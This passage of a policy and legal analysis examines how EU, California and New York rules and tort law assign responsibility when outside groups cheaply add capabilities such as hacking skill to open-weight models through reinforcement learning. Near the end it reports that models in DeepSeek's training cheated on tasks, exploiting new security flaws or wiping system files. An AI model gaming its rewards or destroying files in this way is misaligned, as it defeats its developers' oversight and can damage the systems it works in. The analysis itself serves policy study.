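These fallback values are generally stricter than the real calculation, because a model above either threshold has used more compute than the threshold. A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 29 times the second fallback value. A releaser that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave downstream trainers with a much lower cutoff. But a trainer can often estimate the compute from the number of weights and the amount of training text, and the fallback applies only if that is impossible.

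The Commission chose a fraction so that people who modify small models would not be worse off than those who modify large ones. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. That reasoning suits ordinary fine-tuning, where the model learns from new data. In reasoning RL, the model writes most of the material it learns from, and the improvement depends on how well it responds to the rewards. R1-Zero's fivefold gain on the AIME problems shows that the share of compute may be a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

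In ordinary language, a gain like that is surely a "significant change" in capabilities. Under the guidelines, the one-third figure is only indicative and cases are to be assessed individually, so the Commission could in principle treat the trainer as the provider after a much smaller run. But in its public answers about the guidelines, the Commission tells developers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. A company deciding whether to train an open model would reasonably rely on that answer.

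A downstream trainer that passes the line becomes the provider, but if the model is not classed as a systemic-risk one, its duties are limited and may not include safety testing. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it publishes the model under a qualifying licence, the open-source exemption removes most of the documentation duties.

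If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the downstream trainer takes on the full set of duties, including risk assessment and notification. The trainer can't limit its assessment to the data or weights it changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's thresholds as relatively high and reports that the Commission expects few modifiers to reach them.

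### What the releaser is supposed to foresee

In paragraph 65 of the guidelines, the Commission explains why it moves the strict duties to the trainer. When the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification passes the one-third threshold, the Commission says the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how much the later training will change that risk.

This suggests that the original provider is expected to foresee the effect of smaller modifications, though the guidelines never say so. If a lack of foresight justifies transferring the duty above the line, the duty presumably stays with the original provider below it. On that reading, the releaser of a systemic-risk model would have to consider cheap reasoning RL in its own risk assessment.

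Other parts of the Act give the inference some support. The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The Act also defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread through the businesses and people who use a model, which for an open model include downstream trainers.

But the guidelines define a model's lifecycle by what the provider does to it, or has others do on its behalf. When another party modifies the model, "different considerations" apply, and the guidelines offer the one-third rule. A releaser could therefore argue that a small outside modification falls outside its continuing duties, while the trainer could argue that the modification is too small to make it a provider. Both arguments seem tenable. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and the guidelines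 set out how the Commission intends to enforce it in the meantime.

The premise about foresight is also doubtful. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a long RL run from its first half, so using more compute does not by itself make a gain unforeseeable. Mao and colleagues found that two model snapshots with identical scores responded very differently to the same small run. A releaser may foresee the gains from a large run with a familiar recipe more easily than those from a small run with unusual data.

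Even if the inference is sound, it applies only to those who release systemic-risk models. The Act doesn't require DeepSeek to assess systemic risk for V3, so under this inference DeepSeek has no duty to forecast what someone might add to the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 against the two lines

Suppose an outside group had trained DeepSeek-V3 into R1. DeepSeek did the work itself, so the one-third rule never applied to it, but the published figures show how an outsider would have fared. Assuming again that an hour of RL involves as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, the amounts are:

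| | Training compute | Share of V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's RL | About 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6% |
| The whole R1 programme | About 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3% |
| The one-third line for V3 | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 33.3% |
| V3 itself | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100% |
| The EU's systemic-risk presumption | 10²⁵ FLOP | 345% |

The outside group would have fallen far short of becoming the provider. Measured in chip time, the threshold of a third of V3's total is about 929,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. The group could have repeated R1-Zero's run nine times and stayed below that threshold, as would a project the size of INTELLECT-3. DeepSeek would have remained the provider of V3, with no duty to test for danger, and the group that added the reasoning would have had none of a provider's duties.

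If DeepSeek had published too little for anyone to estimate V3's training compute, the threshold would have been the fallback value of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and R1-Zero's run would have used three times that much. The group would then have become a provider because DeepSeek withheld information, though it would have owed only the light duties in the middle row.

The guidelines also leave some doubt about what compute an RL trainer has to count. For an ordinary model, they count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Much of the compute in an RL run goes into generating the answers that the program then scores, and the guidelines don't specifically mention those answers. A trainer might leave out the compute used to generate them, or at least those that produced no change in the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader measure that includes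 the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer later discards.

Even under the broader measure, a developer need not count the compute used to train a separate model whose answers it copies, or to generate publicly accessible data. Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-3 partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, would not have to count the compute used to train R1. An outside developer can add capabilities to a model this way without getting much closer to either threshold.

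### A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP in two stages

The rules leave a larger gap when two companies together pass the systemic-risk threshold. Take an invented base model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its releaser is below the threshold. An outside company then adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reasoning RL:

8 × 10²⁴ + 2.5 × 10²⁴ = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

2.5 × 10²⁴ / 8 × 10²⁴ = 31.25%

The finished model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the outside company added less than a third of the original model's training compute, so it does not become the provider. The releaser's own model used only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute alone therefore makes neither company the provider of a systemic-risk model, although the Commission could still designate a model as posing systemic risk.

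The result changes if the same company does both stages. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model, even if the company releases the result under a new name. The table shows how much depends on who does the later training and on a small difference in its size:

| Later training | Total | Who provides a systemic-risk model, by compute alone |
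|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the releaser | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | The releaser |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by an outside company | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Nobody |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by an outside company | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | The outside company |

The last row follows from two rules in the guidelines. At 37.5% of the original compute, the outside company becomes the provider of the modified model. It must then add the compute used to train the original model to its own, which brings the total above 10²⁵.

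Companies may not be able to measure their training compute precisely enough to know which row applies to them. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a run reported as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 3 × 10²⁴, which is above the one-third threshold of 2.67 × 10²⁴.

An earlier draft of the guidelines appears to have closed this gap. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a test based on whether the downstream provider knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the compute used "to train and modify the model" exceeded 10²⁵. Under that test, the outside company in the second row would probably have become the provider of a systemic-risk model and would have had to make a new risk assessment covering more than its own modification. The final guidelines kept the one-third rule as the test for becoming a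 provider.

Several small modifications can have the same effect as one large one. If four groups each add 20% of the original compute, one after another, the last model has received 80% more training than the original, but no group has passed the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't set out how to treat such a chain. A regulator might decide that the groups were acting together, or on behalf of the releaser, in which case the releaser would have to count their work as its own. That would be hard to show if the groups were strangers who had only downloaded one another's models.

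When a customer trains a model through a company's own service, the guidelines determine which of them modified it partly by who controls the weights. On a service like Thinking Machines' Tinker, this suggests that the company did. If the customer ran the same training on downloaded weights, the customer would be the modifier. A company that keeps its weights could therefore have more legal responsibility for later training than one that releases them.

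### What changed in 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, and banned certain apps that produce sexual images without consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists nothing on the 10²⁵ presumption or the one-third rule among the package's main changes.

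The European Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for them, but the criteria it describes match the July 2025 text, so it appears to be describing the same version. On its help site for the Act, the Commission repeats the one-third rule and both fallback values, and says it may change its approach as people use more compute to modify models.

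Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher systemic-risk threshold, but the Commission does not appear to have changed it by early December 2026. A higher threshold would also loosen the rules for some downstream trainers, because the first fallback value is a third of the threshold. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ FLOP, that value would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁵.

The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power to enforce the existing rules. Since 2 August it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, though a recall would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

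A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same pretraining run as one model, this grace period can also cover a version released today, but not a model from a new pretraining run. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, so versions that DeepSeek itself later trains from that base may qualify.

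### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, but does not describe those methods in detail. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, adds some of the detail. A provider that signs and follows the code has a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more questions from the Commission.

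The Code's safety and security chapter comes closest to requiring a releaser to test for later gains. Signatories agree to test a model's abilities with methods that reduce the risk of underestimating them, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and giving the model more time on a task. For each misuse scenario they assess, they also agree to match potential misusers' ability to draw out what the model can do.

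That last requirement could be demanding for an open-weight model. A company that counts a skilled hacking group among its likely attackers would seem to need to do an RL run of its own. This is an interpretation, since the chapter does not set a training budget or explicitly require an adversarial fine-tuning test. A signatory could also assume that its likely attackers have little money or skill, and a weak test would then be enough.

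Under the chapter, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable also has to leave a safety margin, which should cover, among other things, capability improvements after the assessment. The signatory's safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it releases the model. Few current safeguards would withstand such attacks once the weights were public. The chapter also suggests staged access, including holding back the weights at first.

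A signatory has to revisit its assessment if it has reason to think its case for release no longer holds. The chapter's examples include further post-training and developments that undermine the original tests. A new RL recipe that made an old model much more capable could qualify. The signatory would then have to update its report to the Commission's AI Office.

The chapter's rules on protecting weights from theft stop applying when a company makes those weights public. The company is therefore relieved of one expensive duty just as it loses control of later training.

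These commitments would make a real difference for a company releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that level, they apply only if the Commission designates the model or the company volunteers. DeepSeek could have published V3 without any of this testing, even if the Code had existed then.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3% of California's threshold, and an R1-Zero-sized run on V3 would still fall far below it.

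Unlike the European guidelines, SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning by name. Its total for training compute includes the original training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that improves its own model therefore can't avoid the law by dividing the training into stages.

The law's computing threshold is harder to apply when the preceding model belongs to someone else. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. If one company publishes a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second applies another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

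If each company counts only the computing it used, neither has reached 10²⁶ operations, so the frontier model has no frontier developer. Under the other reading, the second company must add the original run to its own, and it would then be the frontier developer even though it supplied less than a fifth of the computing.

The second reading fits the words about a preceding model and would stop two companies from splitting a large run between them. But under that reading, a student who fine-tuned a model on one rented chip would also become a frontier developer if the base model had already used more than 10²⁶ operations. The first reading avoids this awkward result by leaving the original company as the only one with duties. The text doesn't settle the point, and a court might reasonably prefer either reading.

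A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of its assessments. If a small company did become the developer through RL, it would not have to publish a safety framework.

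SB 53 applies to open releases. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer above the threshold can't avoid the law by giving its weights away. The developer's required framework must cover how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the law leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer and does not require it to train the model further, as an outsider might. The state can penalise a large developer for failing to run an adversarial fine-tuning test it promised in its framework, but has much less to enforce if the developer never promised one.

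The law also directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department could ask the legislature to clarify whose computing counts toward the threshold, or recommend a different threshold. A lower threshold would help with low-compute reasoning RL only if lawmakers also assigned responsibility for the derivatives.

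### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the legislature then brought it close to California's SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, and uses the same revenue test for large developers. The two-company example therefore raises the same doubt about who the developer is.

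New York differs in other ways, including a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The deadline would help officials respond to a dangerous model, but it does not require anyone to look for capability gains beforehand.

The text that the legislature first passed in June 2025 expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. A company that copied the reasoning of a leading model could therefore have had duties even if it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations itself. R1-Zero would still not have been covered, because it learned from its own attempts and its training run cost $202,000.

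### SB 1047 and its derivatives

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made the original developer clearly responsible for small modifications. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

The bill had a separate category for derivatives of those models, which included exact copies, versions combined with other software, and versions fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with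 the risks of later modifications.

Under SB 1047, a modified version would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would have become its developer. The compute cutoff was 30% of the bill's threshold for covered models, close to Europe's one third. But Europe compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model, while SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, Europe's cutoff would be 10²⁶, more than three times as high as SB 1047's.

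The rules differ most in what they require of the original developer when later training stays below the line:

| Law | When a later trainer takes over | Who must consider smaller modifications |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the guidelines | After using more than a third of the original compute | Not stated, but arguably the original provider of a systemic-risk model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unclear when two companies share the training | Not stated |
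| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million | The original developer |

Developers of open models objected that SB 1047 would make them responsible for the actions of people they could not control. The bill limited the duty to reasonable care, and its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer still controlled. But a careful developer would have had to decide which of many possible training runs to test, and would have risked being sued by the state if it chose wrong.

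SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek-V3 or anything made from it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. R1-Zero appeared less than four months after the veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left out SB 1047's rule for derivatives.

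## Whether a court would hold a releaser liable

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California without a statute that makes developers answer for derivatives of their models. But courts have general rules for deciding who pays when one party injures another. While the bill was pending, an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued that courts could hear negligence claims against AI developers without a new statute. A releaser might therefore have to pay a victim even if no rule required it to test its model. If it did break a testing rule, that might not make it liable to the victim.

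No court appears to have ruled on whether a releaser is liable for harm caused by an ability that someone else added to its open-weight model. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the main American suits so far, and most concern chatbots that the defendants ran themselves. In one, First County Bank v. OpenAI, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. The case resembles an open-weight one in that a user harmed a third party. But OpenAI could have monitored those conversations, whereas a releaser can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

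### Negligence and what a company should foresee

Negligence means causing harm through carelessness. The injured person has to prove four things:

1. **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take care.
2. **Breach:** it was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been.
3. **Causation:** the carelessness led to the harm.
4. **Harm:** the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

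Foreseeability matters to the first three. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, which may be more than the defendant actually foresaw. Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A releaser could be careless about hacking without knowing which training recipe an attacker would use or which hospital they would target.

For breach, American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

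B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of that loss. Suppose a $600,000 training test would lower the chance of a $200 million loss by one percentage point. P × L is $2 million, so the company should have run the test. In practice nobody knows P, and juries rarely see the formula. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

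Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of injury law that clearly applies to AI developers today, and prefers it to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. One reason is that a court deciding a negligence case can consider a model's benefits to the public, many of which earn the developer nothing. Giving the weights away does not exempt a releaser from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares such an exemption to the discredited rule that charities could not be sued for the harm they caused.

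### When someone else commits the crime

A releaser's natural defence is that the attacker caused the harm. A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation, especially if nobody could reasonably have expected it. But it does not break the chain if the risk of that act made the defendant's conduct careless. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule to crimes. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

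Courts are more lenient about ordinary commerce. Car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences, although some will predictably drive badly. Judges can rule that a whole category of defendants has no duty, which ends such cases before a jury hears them. An ordinary open model is more like a car than like anthrax because most people use it lawfully. The comparison with anthrax is stronger if a cheap training run could make the model good at hacking and the releaser had reason to know it.

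A releaser could also compare itself to a maker of parts. In O'Neil v. Crane (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold makers of ship valves and pumps liable for asbestos in products that other companies had supplied. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of everything used with their parts. A base model likewise has more possible uses than any insurer could list. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the asbestos was in separate products, whereas reasoning RL produces the dangerous ability by changing the releaser's own weights.

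In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer supplies weights to a university, which carelessly trains them to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer should not be liable for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to distrust the university. But Ramakrishnan rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification, and leaves open how far their duty should extend.

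### Product liability in the United States

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the suit and treated a chatbot as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A California state court had earlier ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue.

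Product liability might also not apply to open weights, because it covers only commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release might count as commercial if the company made it for commercial advantage, but almost certainly would not otherwise.

The model has also changed since its release. The traditional American rule makes a seller strictly liable for a product that reaches the user without substantial change, and RL that adds a new ability is a substantial change. Some courts make an exception for foreseeable alterations or misuse. An Ohio court held in 1995 that a manufacturer's failure to design against foreseeable misuse could be a defect. But a victim would then have to identify a safer design. No known safeguard reliably stops a trainer from adding hacking skill to open weights, so the victim might have to argue that the company should not have published the weights.

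### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). It would cover a new Qwen model released in January 2027. The 1985 rules still cover products already on the market, but according to the new Directive's introduction, those rules left it unclear what "product" means for new technologies.

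Article 4 of the Directive includes software in its definition of a product. The recitals, which guide interpretation, name AI systems as an example of software but exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". A releaser could argue that a file of weights is only information until someone runs it. That argument seems weak because the weights determine almost everything an AI system does. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also read the Directive as covering models.

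Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Free supply can still be commercial, as it can under the AI Act, but uploading software to an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply.

Alibaba sells cloud computing and DeepSeek sells access to its models, so a victim could argue that their free weights advertise paid services. The companies would reply that they receive neither money nor personal data for the weights, the two signs of commercial supply that the recitals mention. Meta has a weaker claim that the open-source exclusion covers Llama, because the recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run and change the software, and Meta's licence has prohibited military uses. All three companies are based outside the EU, so a victim might have to pursue an importer or the company's European representative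 instead.

### Who becomes the manufacturer after RL

Under Article 8, a person counts as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into use commercially. Cursor would probably count as the manufacturer of a model like Composer 2. Agentica might not count as the manufacturer of its models if a court regarded its work as non-commercial.

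The Directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also increase the risk or create a new hazard. Hacker and Holweg would apply the AI Act's definition, so that whoever becomes a model's new provider also becomes its manufacturer. They think training with human or AI feedback usually qualifies, even below the Commission's one-third threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's definition is hard to apply to general-purpose AI systems, because it compares a changed system with an earlier official assessment, and general-purpose systems generally lack one.

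In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Leyi Zhang supports putting more responsibility on trainers. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and that the law should stop treating it as ordinary use.

But an open licence could leave the releaser liable too. Under the Directive, a manufacturer's control includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification, and a permissive licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this would prevent Alibaba from escaping liability by showing that a later trainer had introduced the defect. The recitals help Alibaba somewhat, since a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A court might also doubt that Alibaba controls changes it never hears about. A licence term against training for cyberattacks would strengthen Alibaba's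 case.

### A hospital attack

In an invented case, a company releases the weights of a base model for free in January 2027, under a permissive licence, and sells hosted access. The model breaks into a practice network in two of 256 attempts. An unknown group spends $100,000 on RL with hacking tasks, after which the model succeeds 60% of the time. The group uses it to lock a hospital's computers. A patient dies because surgery is delayed, and the hospital loses $20 million in income. Police never identify the group, but they find its model on a seized server and trace it to the company's weights.

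The company might have done one of three things before release:

- It ran no test.
- It ran a trial that reached 50%, and published the weights anyway.
- It ran a careful trial that reached only 5%, because the group's better recipe did not yet exist.

In an American court, the patient's family would first have to persuade a judge that the company owed a duty. The company would cite the car dealer and valve maker cases, and the family would cite the anthrax case. Either side could win, and a ruling of no duty would end the case regardless of what tests the company had run.

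If the case continued, the family would need to prove carelessness. Against a company that ran no test, they could point to OpenAI's published test of gpt-oss and to the two successes that repeated sampling would have found with little compute. The company could answer that most releasers do little testing, but a jury may decide that a whole industry is careless. The company that saw 50% and published anyway would be in the worst position, and a jury might add punitive damages for ignoring a known danger. The company whose careful trial reached 5% would have a good defence.

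Causation would be the hardest part to prove. A company that releases open weights has no record of how they are used, so without the seized server the family might never have known which model the group used. The family would also have to show that the company's carelessness led to the harm. If the company ran no test, they would need evidence that a test would have revealed the danger and that a careful company would then have withheld the weights. The company could use the marginal-risk argument as a defence, claiming that the group would otherwise have trained another public model.

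Courts sometimes relax the burden of proving causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was careless because it increased the chance of a certain accident, and that accident happened, a jury could find that the act caused it. Under section 449, the group's crime would not excuse the company if the risk of such crimes was the reason it should have tested. The hospital would have more trouble recovering damages than the family, because American negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances.

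In Europe the family could sue under the Directive, but the hospital could not, because only natural persons can claim. Even if the weights count as a product and the release as commercial, the family would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The recitals describe foreseeable use as lawful, predictable behaviour, which a cyberattack is not. Under Article 13, a third party's crime does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, but this helps the family only if the model was defective. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw, so the family might have a better claim against the maker of the hospital's flawed software.

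A pre-release test would make less difference under the Directive, because liability does not depend on carelessness. It may matter more for a systemic-risk model, because courts presume a defect when a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. The AI Act's duty to carry out adversarial testing might be such a rule.

The family, and in some countries the hospital, could also sue for negligence under national law. They would usually have to prove fault. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier. Hacker and Holweg expect judges to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care.

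Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by testing the original model. If it does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier would be liable. Under this test, the company in the example might escape liability in all three versions, even after seeing a 50% success rate in its own trial, because the published model succeeded less than 1% of the time. That outcome is hard to reconcile with their view that national law can require safeguards against foreseeable modification.

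| Before release | American negligence claim by the family | Claim under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Possible, but causation is hard to prove | Weak, unless a required test was missing |
| Trial reached 50% | Strongest, with possible punitive damages | Weak, because defect is still hard to prove |
| Careful trial reached 5% | Weak | Weak |

### Whether liability discourages testing

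Under American law, a company that finds a danger and releases its model anyway is in a worse legal position than one that never investigated. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate risks, since a bad result can help a victim prove both causation and the developer's knowledge of the risk. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive, but regulators can require many of them to test.

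The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for a company that intends to release the weights whatever the result. A company willing to withhold them after a bad result can avoid the harm, and a good result helps it prove that it took care. Ignorance is also a poor defence if a careful company would have tested. With open weights, a victim's expert can download the original model years later and run the missing test using only methods available at the time of release, which makes it harder for the company to claim that the test would have found nothing.

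European law gives releasers mixed incentives to investigate what RL could add to their models. A manufacturer can escape liability if even the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. What the company itself knew doesn't matter, so not looking doesn't help it use this defence. But the fallback definition of a substantial modification could favour a releaser that doesn't look. If a releaser's risk assessment foresees that outsiders will add hacking skill by RL, the change may no longer count as substantial, and the trainer may not become the new manufacturer. A releaser that failed to foresee the change could more easily argue that the trainer is the new manufacturer. Courts could use the AI Act's definition to avoid this result, but that definition also depends on what the first assessment foresaw.

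Even under strict liability, a company would have reason to avoid evidence that its model could cause harm. Ramakrishnan notes that it might also prefer open release because attacks would be harder to trace. Under negligence, it would have to weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury would consider open release careless.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in harm. For each set of precautions, the table shows their cost plus the developer's expected payout, and then their cost plus the full expected harm. The developer can't pay out more than $5 billion.

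| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected payout | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company saves money by choosing the basic precautions, though the comprehensive ones would be best for society. A negligence rule can lead to better precautions: if courts treated the advanced ones as reasonable care, the company could spend $50 million on them and owe no damages, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic ones. But if courts required the comprehensive precautions, the company would save money by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

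Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not hired independent investigators, or make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability law would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance and have independent parties check the work. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued for relying on injury law instead, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared.

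## What Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do now, and who can require more

Lawsuits give companies some reason not to look for dangerous abilities, so it matters how hard Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta look for them anyway. Meta has promised in writing to train its models in dangerous fields before publishing their weights. Alibaba doesn't mention danger on the page for its largest open model.

### Alibaba

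In August 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them for each token. A year earlier it had withheld the weights of its best model, Qwen3-Max. The Qwen team's Hugging Face page for the new model gives scores on 31 benchmarks, from repairing software to answering legal questions. None of them tests hacking or weapons capabilities, and the page contains nothing on safety testing or on what further training might add.

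The download is the post-trained model, and the page mentions no base version. An outsider can't use it to repeat what DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but can still train it further.

It is hard to judge from outside how much more RL would add. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Alibaba's score rose from 21.6 with Qwen3.7-Max to 56.6 with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba knows whether RL or a better base model produced most of that 35-point rise, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the company had disclosed neither its training data nor its methods and had not yet published a technical report. Its release notes do highlight RL for long tasks with tools. If RL produced most of the rise, more RL might produce another. If a better base model did, a small outside run would probably add less.

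Alibaba expects people to train its models. In its instructions for the earlier Qwen3.6, copied on OproAI, the company advises users to fine-tune with methods that include GRPO, the form of RL that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

Alibaba also puts conditions on some users, for commercial reasons. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) describes two licences. Anyone may use, change and sell the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop in compressed form. A business that sells access to the large model, or builds an AI work assistant on it, needs a separate licence once the business's revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. Alibaba could ask these businesses to test for capabilities their training had added. They are the trainers it could most easily find, and they would already be negotiating with it.

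### DeepSeek

DeepSeek gives outsiders more to work with. Its page for V4 lists a separate base version of V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series. According to 4o4-ai, the company released V4 with a 58-page technical report and an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell it.

V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, against 37 billion for V3. If the cost of an RL run is proportional to that number, repeating R1-Zero's run on V4-Flash would cost about $71,000 instead of $202,000. This estimate is crude, and a modern run would probably use longer answers and cost more. Even so, far more groups could afford a full R1-Zero experiment now than in January 2025.

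In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, also under the MIT licence. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the model scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, higher than any rival with a score in DeepSeek's own table. DeepSeek presented this as a selling point, but it is also a warning, because the skills measured by the test are useful to attackers.

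According to The Next Web, DeepSeek's technical report also describes models that cheated on their tasks during training, occasionally by using newly published security flaws or wiping important system files in their practice environments. Having seen this, DeepSeek can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen that someone else's RL might make its models better at hacking.

### Meta

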